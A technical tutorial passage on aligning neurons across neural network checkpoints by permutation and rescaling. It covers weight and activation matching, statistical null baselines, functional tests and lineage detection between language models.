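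Noise pulls the fitted scale towards zero. In the example, mapping b back to a gives 18/38, or about 0.47, rather than the 0.5 that would undo a doubling. As the match gets worse, the scales fitted in the two directions move further from being reciprocals. The ratio of the vectors' lengths, here about 2.05, treats both checkpoints alike, but it gives a positive scale even for two unrelated neurons.

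Choosing pairs by correlation and then fitting scales may not find the best map PD. With its best scale, a pair with positive a·b leaves a squared error of b·b − (a·b)²/(a·a). The sum of the b·b terms is the same for every pairing, so we can minimise the total error over P and D together by solving a single assignment problem that maximises the total score, where each pair scores max(0, a·b)²/(a·a). These scores give more weight to neurons with large activations in the second checkpoint. Dividing each b by its length first weights all neurons equally.

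### A second estimate from the weights

The weights give an independent estimate of the scale. Let w be a neuron's input weights together with its bias, v its output weights, and w′ and v′ the same quantities for its partner. The input factor is (w·w′)/(w·w) and the output factor is (v·v′)/(v·v). If the partner is a rescaled copy of the neuron, the product of the two factors is 1. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the factors were 4 and 1/4.

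Suppose instead that fine-tuning multiplied the input weights and bias by 1.5 and left the output weights alone. The product is then 1.5, and the neuron contributes 1.5 times as much to the next layer as before. Rescaling symmetry doesn't account for this increase, so the network's computation has changed. A scale factor fitted to the activations would be 1.5 whether or not the output weights had cancelled the increase.

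The input factor can also disagree with the activation estimate. If the input weights are unchanged but the activations are 50% larger, the cause is upstream. An earlier layer may now produce larger outputs, or its neurons may have been rescaled, in which case they should be aligned before the weights are compared. In a transformer, a changed normalisation gain has the same effect until it is folded into the weights. All of these factors mean little if w and w′ point in very different directions.

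In a gated MLP, the input factor comes from the up-projection row, and the gate row's factor should be close to 1. GELU has no exact scaling symmetry, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes the same of softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. For these activations, a fitted scale describes how the responses differ, but writing it into the weights would change the function.

### Writing the map into the weights

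Recall that R and R′ have one row per input and that RPD should be close to R′. To put the first checkpoint's neurons in the order and scale of the second, replace

- the incoming weights W with DPᵀW,
- the bias b with DPᵀb, and
- the next layer's weights V with VPD⁻¹.

For the two-neuron network, these formulas give the swapped and rescaled version from the first section. The next layer's bias does not change. In exact arithmetic, the rewritten checkpoint computes the same function as the original, so if its outputs differ by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake.

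In a transformer, permuting or rescaling an MLP's hidden neurons changes only that MLP's own matrices. Verma and colleagues did not permute the residual stream because that would require permuting many other weights. For a gated MLP, the scale factors go into the up-projection only.

### Matching by weights alone

One can also compute the pairing scores from the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the score for neurons i and j is the dot product of their input weights plus the dot product of their output weights, and solving one assignment problem gives the best pairing. Deeper networks are harder because the output weights of one layer are the input weights of the next, so the score for neurons i and j depends on how the neurons in adjacent layers are matched.

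Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. They do this by showing that any quadratic assignment problem, which is already known to be NP-hard, can be rewritten as an alignment problem. Given two square matrices C and D, the quadratic assignment problem is to find the permutation P that minimises the sum of the entrywise products of PCPᵀ and D. A middle layer of a network instead has two permutations, P for its rows and Q for its columns. To force these to be equal, the proof adds a large multiple λ of the identity matrix to C and subtracts it from D. This creates a term of size λ² that penalises any difference between P and Q, so the best solution has P = Q and also solves the quadratic assignment problem. If the complexity classes P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, no polynomial-time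 algorithm can even guarantee an alignment within a constant factor of the best one.

Their practical method, which they call weight matching, changes one layer's permutation at a time:

1. Start with the identity permutation in every layer.
2. Pick a layer and hold the permutations of all other layers fixed.
3. Score each pair of neurons by the dot product of their input weights plus the dot product of their output weights, with the neighbouring layers in their current order.
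4. Solve the assignment problem for that layer.
5. Go through the other layers in random order in the same way, and repeat until nothing changes.

This is coordinate descent, in which each step improves one group of variables while the rest stay fixed. It must stop because every change raises the total similarity and there are only finitely many permutations. But it may stop at a solution that is not the best overall, even though no change to a single layer can improve it.

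Making more than one pass over the layers is worth the time. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example in which two networks each have two first-layer neurons with nearly identical input weights, 1 and 1 + ε. The next layer uses only the first neuron in one network and only the second in the other. A single pass that compares only input weights pairs the neurons based on the tiny difference ε, and averaging the two networks then halves the output. Weight matching also compares the output weights, so it pairs the two neurons that the networks use. With two ImageNet classifiers, stopping after a single pass reduced the accuracy of the averaged network from 51% to about 7%.

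Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, argue that weight matching still fixes permutations too early. Each step sets a complete permutation, so a mistake in one layer affects the scores in the next, and the result can depend on the random order in which layers are processed. They instead work from input to output and keep a soft matching matrix for most of the process. In each layer, they solve the assignment problem, reorder the score matrix to match the solution, and raise its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions) to a power τ. They then mix the result with the identity matrix, using weights τ and 1 − τ. As τ falls from 1 to 0, the soft matrix turns into a permutation, which ordinary weight matching then refines. In their hardest tests, on independently trained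 neural radiance fields (networks that each store one three-dimensional scene), they report lower loss barriers than with existing methods.

Much of this difficulty disappears when matching a transformer to a fine-tuned version of it. The MLPs in different blocks interact only through the residual stream. If the stream has not been rotated or reordered, it can be held fixed, and matching the neurons in each block is then a separate assignment problem with an exact solution.

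Weight matching does require a correction for scale, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by 4 and dividing its output weights by 4 changes both dot products. One remedy is to balance each neuron first, rescaling it so that its input and output weights have equal lengths, as weight decay favours. This makes any two rescaled copies of the same ReLU neuron identical. In a network with several hidden layers, balancing one layer changes the input weights of the next, so one has to repeat the balancing until the scale factors stop changing.

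### Learning the permutation through the loss

The third method of Ainsworth and colleagues looks for the permutation that gives the lowest loss when one averages the two networks' weights. Gradient descent cannot search over permutations directly, because they do not change continuously. The method therefore trains an ordinary set of weights, θ, as a stand-in for the permuted second network. Each step does the following:

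1. Use weight matching to find the permutation of the second network that comes closest to θ.
2. Average that permuted network with the first network and compute the loss of the average.
3. Compute the gradient as if θ itself had been in the average, and update θ.

This trick of ignoring a discrete step when computing gradients is called a straight-through estimator. Training starts with θ equal to the first network, so the first permutation is the one that weight matching finds. The method gave the best results of the three, but it took far more compute and the improvement was fairly small.

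This method is also less suited to comparing features, because it selects the pairing that makes the averaged network work well, and that pairing may not match neurons that respond to the same things. The loss of the averaged network is then not independent evidence that the neurons match, since the pairing was chosen using that loss.

### Activations or weights

Ainsworth and colleagues found that activation matching and weight matching led to similar loss barriers, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster and needed no data. They suggested applying matching to fine-tuned models, but tested only pairs of independently trained models.

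For related checkpoints, weight similarity mostly shows which parent neuron a given neuron came from, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. Activation correlation shows which parent neuron it now behaves most like. The two scores can give different matches, for example when changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to a neuron whose own weights have hardly changed.

Weights also help with neurons that rarely fire, and they can distinguish two neurons that respond identically but affect later layers differently. Activations work better when two sets of weights differ only in directions that the inputs seldom take, since this difference hardly affects behaviour. Activations also let one match each layer without first aligning the layers below. Running both methods takes little compute, and any pair on which they disagree is worth examining.

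### Layers of different widths

When one checkpoint is a pruned or widened version of the other, a rectangular assignment matches each neuron in the narrower layer to a different neuron in the wider layer and leaves the rest of the wider layer unmatched.

Khosla and Williams object that rectangular assignment makes a wide layer look similar to everything. In their example, layers X and Y have three neurons each and are uncorrelated with each other, while Z has six neurons and correlates perfectly with both. Z scores 1 with both X and Y, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike.

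An alternative, soft matching, comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving goods between places at the lowest cost. Each of the h neurons in the first layer holds 1/h units of mass, and each of the h′ neurons in the second must receive 1/h′. The algorithm chooses how much mass to move between each pair of neurons, maximising the sum of each amount times the pair's correlation. When the layers have equal widths, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. In the example, Z scores only 0.5 with X and with Y.

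The choice between rectangular assignment and soft matching depends on whether the goal is to match individual neurons or to compare whole layers. Suppose pruning removes one of three uncorrelated neurons and leaves the other two untouched. Rectangular assignment gives a score of 1, which correctly shows that both survivors have a counterpart in the parent. Soft matching gives 2/3, because the removed neuron's weight must still be assigned to the survivors. That score is a reasonable measure of how similar the layers are as wholes. However, soft matching can split a neuron among several partners, and such a neuron has no single scale factor. Rectangular assignment therefore stays closer to a permutation with scaling for a pruned descendant.

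Another option is to keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. This works for layers of any two widths and does not force a match on a neuron that has no counterpart. In the earlier table, it pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched. Greedy matching picked the same two pairs first, but the best assignment does not pair A1 with B1. Mutual nearest neighbours are useful for finding reliable pairs, but they do not give a complete map to apply to the weights.

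### Several checkpoints

Matching several checkpoints two at a time can give inconsistent results. Following a neuron from checkpoint A to B, then to C, then back to A may lead to a different neuron in A.

The simplest remedy is to match every checkpoint to one anchor and compare the others through it. Verma and colleagues did this with a group of MLPs, using the first as the anchor. When several models descend from one parent, the parent is the obvious choice. Independent runs have no natural anchor, and choosing an unusual one would affect every comparison.

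Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, matched networks to their average. For each period in a dated collection of posts or reviews, Guan trained ten classifiers from different random seeds and represented each hidden neuron by its concatenated input and output weights. Guan averaged these vectors across the ten networks, matched each network to the average by solving an assignment problem, and repeated both steps until they converged. Guan did not remove the positive rescaling of ReLU neurons and notes that this may have inflated the measured distances between networks. Balancing the neurons before matching would remove the rescaling.

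Ainsworth and colleagues also extended weight matching to several networks and tested it on up to 32. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses no anchor and instead gives each network a permutation into one shared ordering. Applying A's permutation and then the inverse of B's maps A's neurons to B's, so following these maps around any loop of networks returns every neuron to itself. Crisostomi developed this method for networks that share a task but start from different initialisations.

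### Cost for a layer of 11,000 neurons

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 11,008 neurons in each MLP. A similarity matrix for one MLP has about 121 million entries, which take up 0.5 gigabytes in single precision and 1 gigabyte in double.

Storing the activations can take far more memory than storing the similarity matrix. Ten thousand tokens need about 0.44 gigabytes per checkpoint, and a million need 44. But correlations and scale factors depend only on the sum and sum of squares for each neuron and the sum of products for each pair. One can therefore process the text in batches, updating these totals and discarding the activations, which keeps memory use close to that of the similarity matrix for any amount of text.

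For a million tokens, the products for one layer take about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. Running the model on the same text takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for each checkpoint, roughly sixty times as many. It therefore makes sense to collect the totals for several layers in one run. Scoring by weights doesn't require running the model.

In the worst case, the time to solve the assignment problem grows with the cube of the width. Here that means about 1.3 × 10¹² steps, or some 22 minutes at a billion steps per second. Problems in which most neurons have one clear partner usually take much less time. Ainsworth and colleagues report that weight matching across whole networks on a single V100 graphics card took 3 seconds for an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 194 seconds for a very wide ResNet-20. Soft matching is slower, and Khosla and Williams give its running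 time as proportional to n³ log n for layers of n neurons. Mutual nearest neighbours are the easiest to compute, since one needs only the largest entry in each row and column and can compute the matrix in blocks without holding all of it in memory.

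## Checking a matching against chance and against function

As noted in the first section, an assignment algorithm returns a pairing even for two layers of random noise, because some permutation always has the highest total score. A neuron without a counterpart is paired with whichever partner reduces the other pairs' total score least.

Choosing each neuron's partner from thousands of candidates also inflates the correlations of the matched pairs. The correlation between two unrelated neurons over N independent inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The largest of 11,008 such correlations, one for each neuron in a Llama 2 MLP, is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above zero. The best match for a neuron with no counterpart will therefore have a correlation of about 0.37 with 100 inputs and about 0.04 with 10,000.

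That estimate is far too low for neurons that rarely fire, such as the earlier one that fires on 2 of 10,000 tokens. Suppose each of its 11,008 candidates also fires on two tokens, chosen at random. About four candidates will share one of its tokens by chance, each with a correlation of about 0.5. To interpret a correlation, one therefore needs to know what correlations the same procedure gives when no true match exists.

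### Recovering a planted permutation

The easiest check tests the code on a copy of a model whose hidden neurons have been shuffled with a known permutation. The matching method should undo the shuffle.

In October 2026, Horioka and colleagues ran this test on a five-layer MLP with random weights and on two trained image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, with five random seeds. Weight matching returned every neuron to its original position. OT4P, which uses gradient descent to search a continuous space that contains the permutations, recovered all of the MLP's neurons and just over 99% of the classifiers'. A variant of OT4P that aligned one layer at a time, without correcting earlier mistakes, recovered only 55–60% of ResNet18's neurons. On neural radiance fields, OT4P was sensitive to its temperature setting, recovering about 99% of the neurons at two temperatures but 15% at a third.

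Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. A shuffled copy has the same weights as the original, so each neuron normally has one perfect partner. Weight matching also scored 100% on shuffled radiance fields, but it did much worse on fields trained from different initialisations. Horioka and colleagues averaged the weights of two such networks after alignment and measured the quality of the rendered images in decibels, where higher is better. Weight matching reached 11.1, compared with 6.2 without alignment, 14.4 for their own method and 16.2 for activation matching.

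Rescaling the copy's neurons by known factors, adding noise to its weights, or training it a little after the shuffle makes the test harder. For a parent and its fine-tuned descendant, shuffling the descendant before matching is also useful. Weight matching starts from the identity permutation, and an assignment solver may break ties by position, so a method that returns the identity may have found the right pairs or may have returned its starting order unchanged. After a known shuffle, only a method that finds the pairs will return the shuffled order.

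### Matching on one half and scoring on the other

The next check is to divide the text into two halves, find the permutation and scale factors on the first, and score the same pairs on the second. Correlations that arose by chance do not carry over, so the unrelated pair that reached 0.37 on 100 inputs will score about zero on the next 100. The split should be between documents, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and splitting within a document would leak information between the halves.

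It also helps to match neurons separately on each half of the sample and count how many get the same partner both times. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* ran a similar check on two independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters, varying the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens. The set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew. The study used 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and compute, a thousand times as many as Verma and colleagues used to merge MLPs.

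### Mismatching the inputs

Shuffling the rows of one activation matrix shows how well the procedure matches neurons by chance. Each neuron keeps its firing rate and extreme values, but its activation on one token is now compared with its candidate's activation on another.

The whole matching has to be run again after each shuffle, because rescoring the old pairs would leave out the advantage of picking the best of thousands of candidates and give a baseline near zero. If k out of K shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (k + 1)/(K + 1), so with 19 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

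*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026) is the largest use of this check so far. It compared pairs of similarly sized language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), which were trained independently and have different designs. The models ranged from 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair, the study ran about 10 million tokens through both models, correlated every MLP neuron in one with every MLP neuron in the other, regardless of layer, and kept the mutual nearest neighbours. Because the families tokenize text differently, it averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared.

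Its main finding is that larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of them. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest model, with about 40,000 neurons, to the largest, with 2 million, the number of matches would therefore grow by a factor of 7 to 15, and the matched fraction would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Vision models gave similar exponents, except for the DINOv3 family, which showed no clear trend. By the study's measures, the matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest did not.

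About 20 to 100 matches remained when the inputs were mismatched, and this number did not grow systematically with model size. The paper plots the normal match counts without listing them, but it describes the drop as a collapse. Even 100 matches would be only 0.25% of the neurons in the smallest models.

That baseline is lower than simple theory predicts. If the scores between two layers of n neurons were independent noise, each score would be the largest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2n − 1). There are n² scores, so about n/2 pairs would be mutual nearest neighbours by chance. The real baseline is probably lower because a few neurons are the nearest neighbour of many others, and each of those few can have only one mutual partner. The formula therefore can't replace running the check on the actual activations.

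### Circular shifts

Shuffling individual tokens underestimates the correlation expected by chance when activations change slowly. For example, a neuron that responds to French stays active for a whole passage. If activations stay roughly constant for 50 tokens at a time, 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the best of 11,008 unrelated candidates will correlate at about 0.27. A token shuffle breaks up these runs and gives about 0.04, so a match at 0.2 would look highly significant even though it is weaker than the best match expected by chance.

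A circular shift avoids this. It moves all of one model's activations down by s rows and wraps the last s rows around to the top. Each run stays intact, except the one at the join, but now lines up with different text.

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used circular shifts to check matches against chance across three independently trained models that process video, sound and text. They matched features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to write activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each series of activations covered 13,383 moments of a television comedy. They tried all 12,044 shifts between 5% and 95% of the series' length and re-solved the assignment problem for each. The real matched correlations averaged between 0.51 and 0.53, more than 13 times the highest value from any shift.

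Shifts do not correct for how the candidates were chosen. Zhang and colleagues selected the features in each model that best tracked the same brain recordings, which alone would make the features correlate to some extent. The same problem arises if one selects neurons in both checkpoints because they respond to medical text and then reports how well they match.

Trying every shift was practical because each model had fewer than 200 selected features. With 11,008 neurons, each assignment takes up to 22 minutes, so trying 12,044 shifts could take about six months, but 99 shifts are enough for a p-value of 0.01.

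### Rotated layers and untrained networks

Two layers can beat all of these baselines because they hold similar information overall, even if their individual neurons do not correspond. To test individual neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) multiplied one model's activations by a random matrix that is approximately a rotation, so that each new coordinate mixes all the neurons in the layer. The paper defines a neuron's excess correlation as its best correlation with the real neurons of another model minus its best correlation with such mixtures, averaged over the other models. Among five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds, about 1.3% of the reference model's neurons (1,253 of 98,304) had an excess correlation above 0.5.

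Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models from different seeds through training. The share of neurons above 0.5 rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. They scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 1.3%. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.4% passed 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint passed again at a later one.

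A matching between a parent and its fine-tuned descendant will usually beat a rotated baseline easily, since most neurons have barely changed. A more demanding test compares each neuron's correlation with its partner to its correlation with the best other candidate.

Comparing untrained networks shows how many matches the architecture and the inputs produce without training. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found very few matches between randomly initialised networks, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. This is a good baseline for independent runs, but two early checkpoints of one run can also match because they retain much of the same initial weights. Matching each checkpoint to the initialisation shows how much of the agreement was there before training.

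### Comparing weights with activations

Two independent random permutations of h neurons agree on one neuron on average, whatever h is, because each neuron has a 1/h chance of getting the same partner in both. So if matching by weights and matching by activations give the same partner for even 50 of 11,008 neurons, the agreement is not due to chance. In a gated MLP, one can also compare the matching from the gate with the matching from the up-projection.

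However, the two kinds of evidence overlap. A neuron's activations depend on its input weights, so some agreement between activations and input weights is built in. Matching once by activations and once by output weights alone is a stricter test, because a neuron's activations don't depend on its output weights. This test also begins to address what the neuron does.

### Whether a matched pair does the same work

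A pair can pass every check so far and still play different roles in the two models. The quickest way to look for a difference is to read the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. This catches obvious mismatches but shows little about the rest of a neuron's activation range. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a language model read the top contexts of two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B and labelled both as JavaScript-related, though only one had a match in another model. The study then used each neuron's average activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the matched neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

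A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If both checkpoints represent the residual stream in the same basis, one can compare the two neurons' output vectors directly by cosine similarity. Independent training runs have different bases, so their vectors are not comparable coordinate by coordinate. One can instead multiply each vector by its model's unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every next token, and compare those effects. This requires a shared vocabulary and misses the neuron's effects through later layers.

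Ablation, which sets a neuron to zero and records how the model's predictions change, captures the indirect effects too. Nandan and colleagues ablated whole groups of neurons and measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Zeroing all the shared neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. GPT-2 Small seems unlikely to make so little use of about 95% of its MLP neurons, so this result needs replication. Even if it holds, it shows only that the shared neurons matter as a group, not that the two neurons in any pair do the same thing.

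Ablations also need a fair control, since removing a very active neuron usually does more damage than removing a less active one. Zhang and colleagues compared their selected features with others of similar firing rate and average activation. In one of the three models, zeroing 98 selected features lowered accuracy on a question-answering test from 61.3% to 51.7%, a drop 9.1 points larger than zeroing the controls caused. The other two models showed almost no extra damage. The controls were imperfect because they had lower activations than the selected features on individual tokens, where the zeroing takes place.

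The most direct test is to exchange the two neurons. Both checkpoints process the same text, and at each token one replaces the activation of the neuron in B with c times the activation of its partner in A, where c is the fitted scale. If B's loss is L normally, L₀ with the neuron set to zero and Lₓ after the exchange, then

(L₀ − Lₓ)/(L₀ − L)

is the fraction of the neuron's contribution that the substitute preserves. For losses of 2.00, 2.10 and 2.01, it is 0.9. One should measure the losses on tokens where either neuron fires, as a single neuron hardly affects the average over all text, and repeat the exchange with the second-best candidate for comparison. The fraction is unreliable if zeroing the neuron barely changes the loss.

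This exchange leaves B's output weights in place, so it tests only whether the two activations are interchangeable. For related checkpoints with a common residual stream, one can also test whether the output weights are interchangeable by replacing the neuron's output weights in B with its partner's, divided by c. Stitching extends the exchange from one neuron to a whole layer.

### A perfect correlation with opposite effects

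Suppose a small classifier reads product reviews and computes a score, which a sigmoid turns into the probability that the review is positive. One neuron has activation 1 if the review contains the word "cheap" and 0 otherwise. The parent model was trained on grocery reviews, where "cheap" is praise, and the neuron's output weight is 2. Fine-tuning on reviews of luxury hotels, where "cheap" is a complaint, changes this output weight to −2 and leaves the input weights unchanged. For simplicity, the rest of each network contributes nothing to the score of a review containing the word.

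The two neurons have a correlation of 1, a scale factor of 1 and identical top inputs, and exchanging their activations changes nothing. Yet the parent model gives a review containing "cheap" an 88% probability of being positive, and the fine-tuned model gives it 12%.

Ablation can miss the difference as well. Zeroing the neuron moves both models' predictions to 50%, with a KL divergence of 0.33 in each case. Someone who compared only the sizes of these effects would conclude that the neurons have the same function. The neurons differ in the sign of the output weight and in the direction ablation moves the prediction, so one should compare ablation effects output by output.

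The activations can also differ in a way that barely lowers their correlation. If a neuron fires at strength 1 on the same 100 of 1,000 tokens in both checkpoints, and the fine-tuned version also fires on one extra token, the correlation is still 0.994. If that token belongs to a phrase that triggers a new behaviour, the extra firing may be the only difference that matters.

### Neurons that are dead, duplicated or tied to position or frequency

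Dead and duplicated neurons cause trouble with any method. Dead neurons need to be matched by their weights, as before. Duplicated neurons respond identically within one checkpoint, so swapping their partners leaves the total correlation unchanged, and the solver can match them differently on each half of the data. Zeroing one of them may also do little damage because the other still carries the signal.

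A neuron that tracks a token's position in the text will correlate with any other neuron that does so, even in an unrelated model. This correlation is real, so it persists on new text and exceeds the correlation left after shuffling tokens. To isolate it, one can pair each sequence in one model with a different sequence of the same length in the other, so that the positions still line up but the words do not. If the text consists of sequences of 1,024 tokens laid end to end, circularly shifting one model's activations by a multiple of 1,024 tokens does the same. For neurons that track how common a token is, one can shuffle tokens only among others of similar frequency. Position and frequency are real features, but a match based on them is not evidence that two neurons share anything more specific.

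| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The method does not recover a planted permutation | a coding error, an inverted permutation or a poor local optimum | test one layer alone, then try other starting points |
| A neuron outputs zero on every input | the neuron is dead, or the sample lacks the inputs it responds to | add more varied text, and match by weights |
| The correlation is high on the first half and near zero on the second | too few tokens, or a neuron that rarely fires | count the tokens on which both neurons fire, and enlarge the sample |
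| The partner changes from one half to the other, but the correlation stays high | duplicated neurons | correlate neurons within each checkpoint, and treat duplicates as a group |
| The correlation is high, but zeroing either neuron changes little | a duplicate that still carries the signal, or small output weights | zero the whole group, and check the size of the output weights |
| The correlation survives pairing different sequences of equal length | both neurons track position | subtract each neuron's mean at each position, and match again |
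| The correlation survives shuffling among tokens of similar frequency | both neurons track frequency | subtract each neuron's mean in each frequency band, and match again |
| Real neurons match no better than random mixtures of neurons | the layers share information but not individual neurons | try a more general map |
| Weights and activations give different partners | duplicated neurons, or changes in earlier layers | compare output weights, and exchange each candidate in turn |
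| Activations agree, but zeroing the neurons moves predictions in different directions | later weights use the neuron differently | compare output weights, then trace the effect through later layers |

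## What matching finds in fine-tuned and further-pretrained models

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's neurons in place, so the baseline for related checkpoints is to match each neuron to the one with the same index. A different permutation is worth using only if it aligns the two checkpoints better on held-out text.

### Why neurons keep their places

Fine-tuning has no obvious way to reorder neurons. For neurons 3 and 8 to swap places, the weights of each would have to change in small steps into the other's. The swap would not lower the loss, because the network computes the same function before and after it.

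*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) makes a related argument about continuous symmetries, such as rotations of the residual stream. Rotating the stream leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction and a gradient step does not rotate the stream. The map that aligns a parent model with its descendant should therefore stay close to the identity, while the map between two independent runs should look random.

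The argument applies only to individual training steps, and steps that contain no rotation can still add up to a rotation, much as a falling cat turns over without any angular momentum. Zhang and Goldstein also concede that the widely used optimiser Adam does not treat all rotations alike. They consider only symmetries that preserve distances between sets of weights, and rescaling a neuron does not preserve them, so the argument gives no reason to expect scale factors to stay at 1.

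To test where the order comes from, they trained four small language models, using two random seeds and two datasets (web text and mathematics). The models' embedding matrices lined up position by position only when the models shared a seed, whether or not they had the same training data. The test concerns channels of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but it suggests that the initial weights fix the order and that training preserves it. Crisostomi likewise treats interference between tasks, not alignment, as the main difficulty in merging models fine-tuned from one parent.

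To test whether a permutation improves on pairing neurons by index, one can match the neurons on half of the text and use the other half to check those whose partner has a different index. The check compares each neuron's correlation with its new partner to its correlation with the neuron at the same index in the other checkpoint. If the new partner's correlation is only 0.001 higher, the solver probably swapped two near-duplicate neurons in the parent. A rise from 0.2 to 0.9 would be good evidence that the neuron has moved.

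Index identity is also much easier to confirm than an arbitrary permutation. In another experiment, Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer and an embedding matrix of zeros, kept all other weights, and continued its pretraining. After 1.6 billion tokens, their best permutation matched 110 of the 896 residual channels to their original positions. This was not significant under their test, because the test allows for a search over all 896! permutations. But a random permutation leaves only one channel in place on average, and the chance of it leaving 110 or more is about 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

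### Testing 210 pairs of models for common descent

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether neurons keep their indices, to find out whether one model descends from another. In each transformer block, they match neurons by solving the assignment problem on the cosine similarities of their up-projection weights. They then compute the Spearman rank correlation between each neuron's index and its partner's. The correlation is 1 if every neuron has the same index as its partner, and close to 0 if the partners are random.

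The p-value is exact for independent runs. Initialisation and training treat a layer's neurons alike, so every ordering of the first model's neurons was equally likely, however the second model was trained. Since this holds for each block separately, Zhu and colleagues can combine the p-values of all 32 blocks by Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. A second version of the test uses hidden activations on sequences of random tokens instead of weights.

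The 21 models tested all have the Llama-7B architecture and descend from six separately trained base models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. Both versions of the test gave every related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent at full precision. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

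The related models include Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 by way of CodeLlama. Zhu and colleagues put the further training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. So the original neuron order is still clearly detectable after a great deal of further pretraining. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable, because their outputs differ more between CodeLlama and its parent, Llama 2, than between two independently trained models.

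The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B. Comparing Llama 2-70B with Llama 3.1-70B, from the same developer, gave a p-value of 0.57, as expected for independently trained models.

To test whether shared training data makes independently trained models look related, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 for up-projection weights and from 0.12 to 0.48 for activations. This is a good control for false positives, though 18 billion tokens is a short run for a model of this size.

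### Matching the gate and the up-projection separately

Anyone can defeat a test based on neuron indices by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues devised a test that does not use them. They match the neurons of the two models once by the outputs of the gate projection and once by those of the up-projection, then compute the rank correlation between the two matchings. Because a neuron's gate row and up-projection row in a gated MLP have to move together, both matchings should recover the same shuffle if the models are related.

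To check this, they disguised Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned descendants by permuting, rotating and rescaling their weights in ways that preserve the outputs. They then compared each disguised model with the original Llama 2, so matching neurons in these pairs clearly requires a permutation. The tests based on index identity detected no relationship, with p-values between 0.24 and 0.86. The new test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, as it did on the 69 undisguised related pairs.

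Its p-values for independent pairs were close to uniform, which implies that independently trained models of this kind share far fewer than 1% of their neurons at the same depth, if a neuron counts as shared only when the two matchings agree on it. Suppose the matchings agreed on 1% of the neurons in every block and were otherwise random. With 11,008 neurons per block, the rank correlation would be about one standard deviation above zero in each block, and combining 32 blocks would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻⁷. The GPT-2 studies in the previous section found more shared neurons, between about 1% and 6%, but they used a looser criterion that did not require two separate matchings to agree.

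### What the p-values leave open

A tiny p-value shows that two models are related. It does not show that most of their neurons match. If a fraction f of a layer's neurons match their own index and the rest fall at random, the rank correlation r is about f. Zhu and colleagues convert it to a p-value through

t = r √((h − 2)/(1 − r²)),

which follows a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom if the models are independent. For h = 11,008 and r = 0.1, t is about 10.5 and the p-value is about 3.6 × 10⁻²⁶. A single layer in which nine neurons out of ten have random partners therefore already gives overwhelming evidence of common descent.

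Combining the layers makes the p-value even less informative about the size of the overlap. Even if only about 7% of the neurons in each of the 32 blocks matched their own index, the combined p-value would be below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. All 69 related pairs have p-values below this threshold, so the p-value cannot be used to distinguish a descendant with 7% of its neurons matching from one with all of them matching, or a lightly fine-tuned chat model from Llemma.

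Zhu and colleagues do not report the fraction of neurons matched for any pair, but one of their experiments allows a rough estimate. They replaced one MLP in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with a new one that had random weights and twice as many neurons. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding MLP in Llama 2. They did this for each of the 32 blocks in turn.

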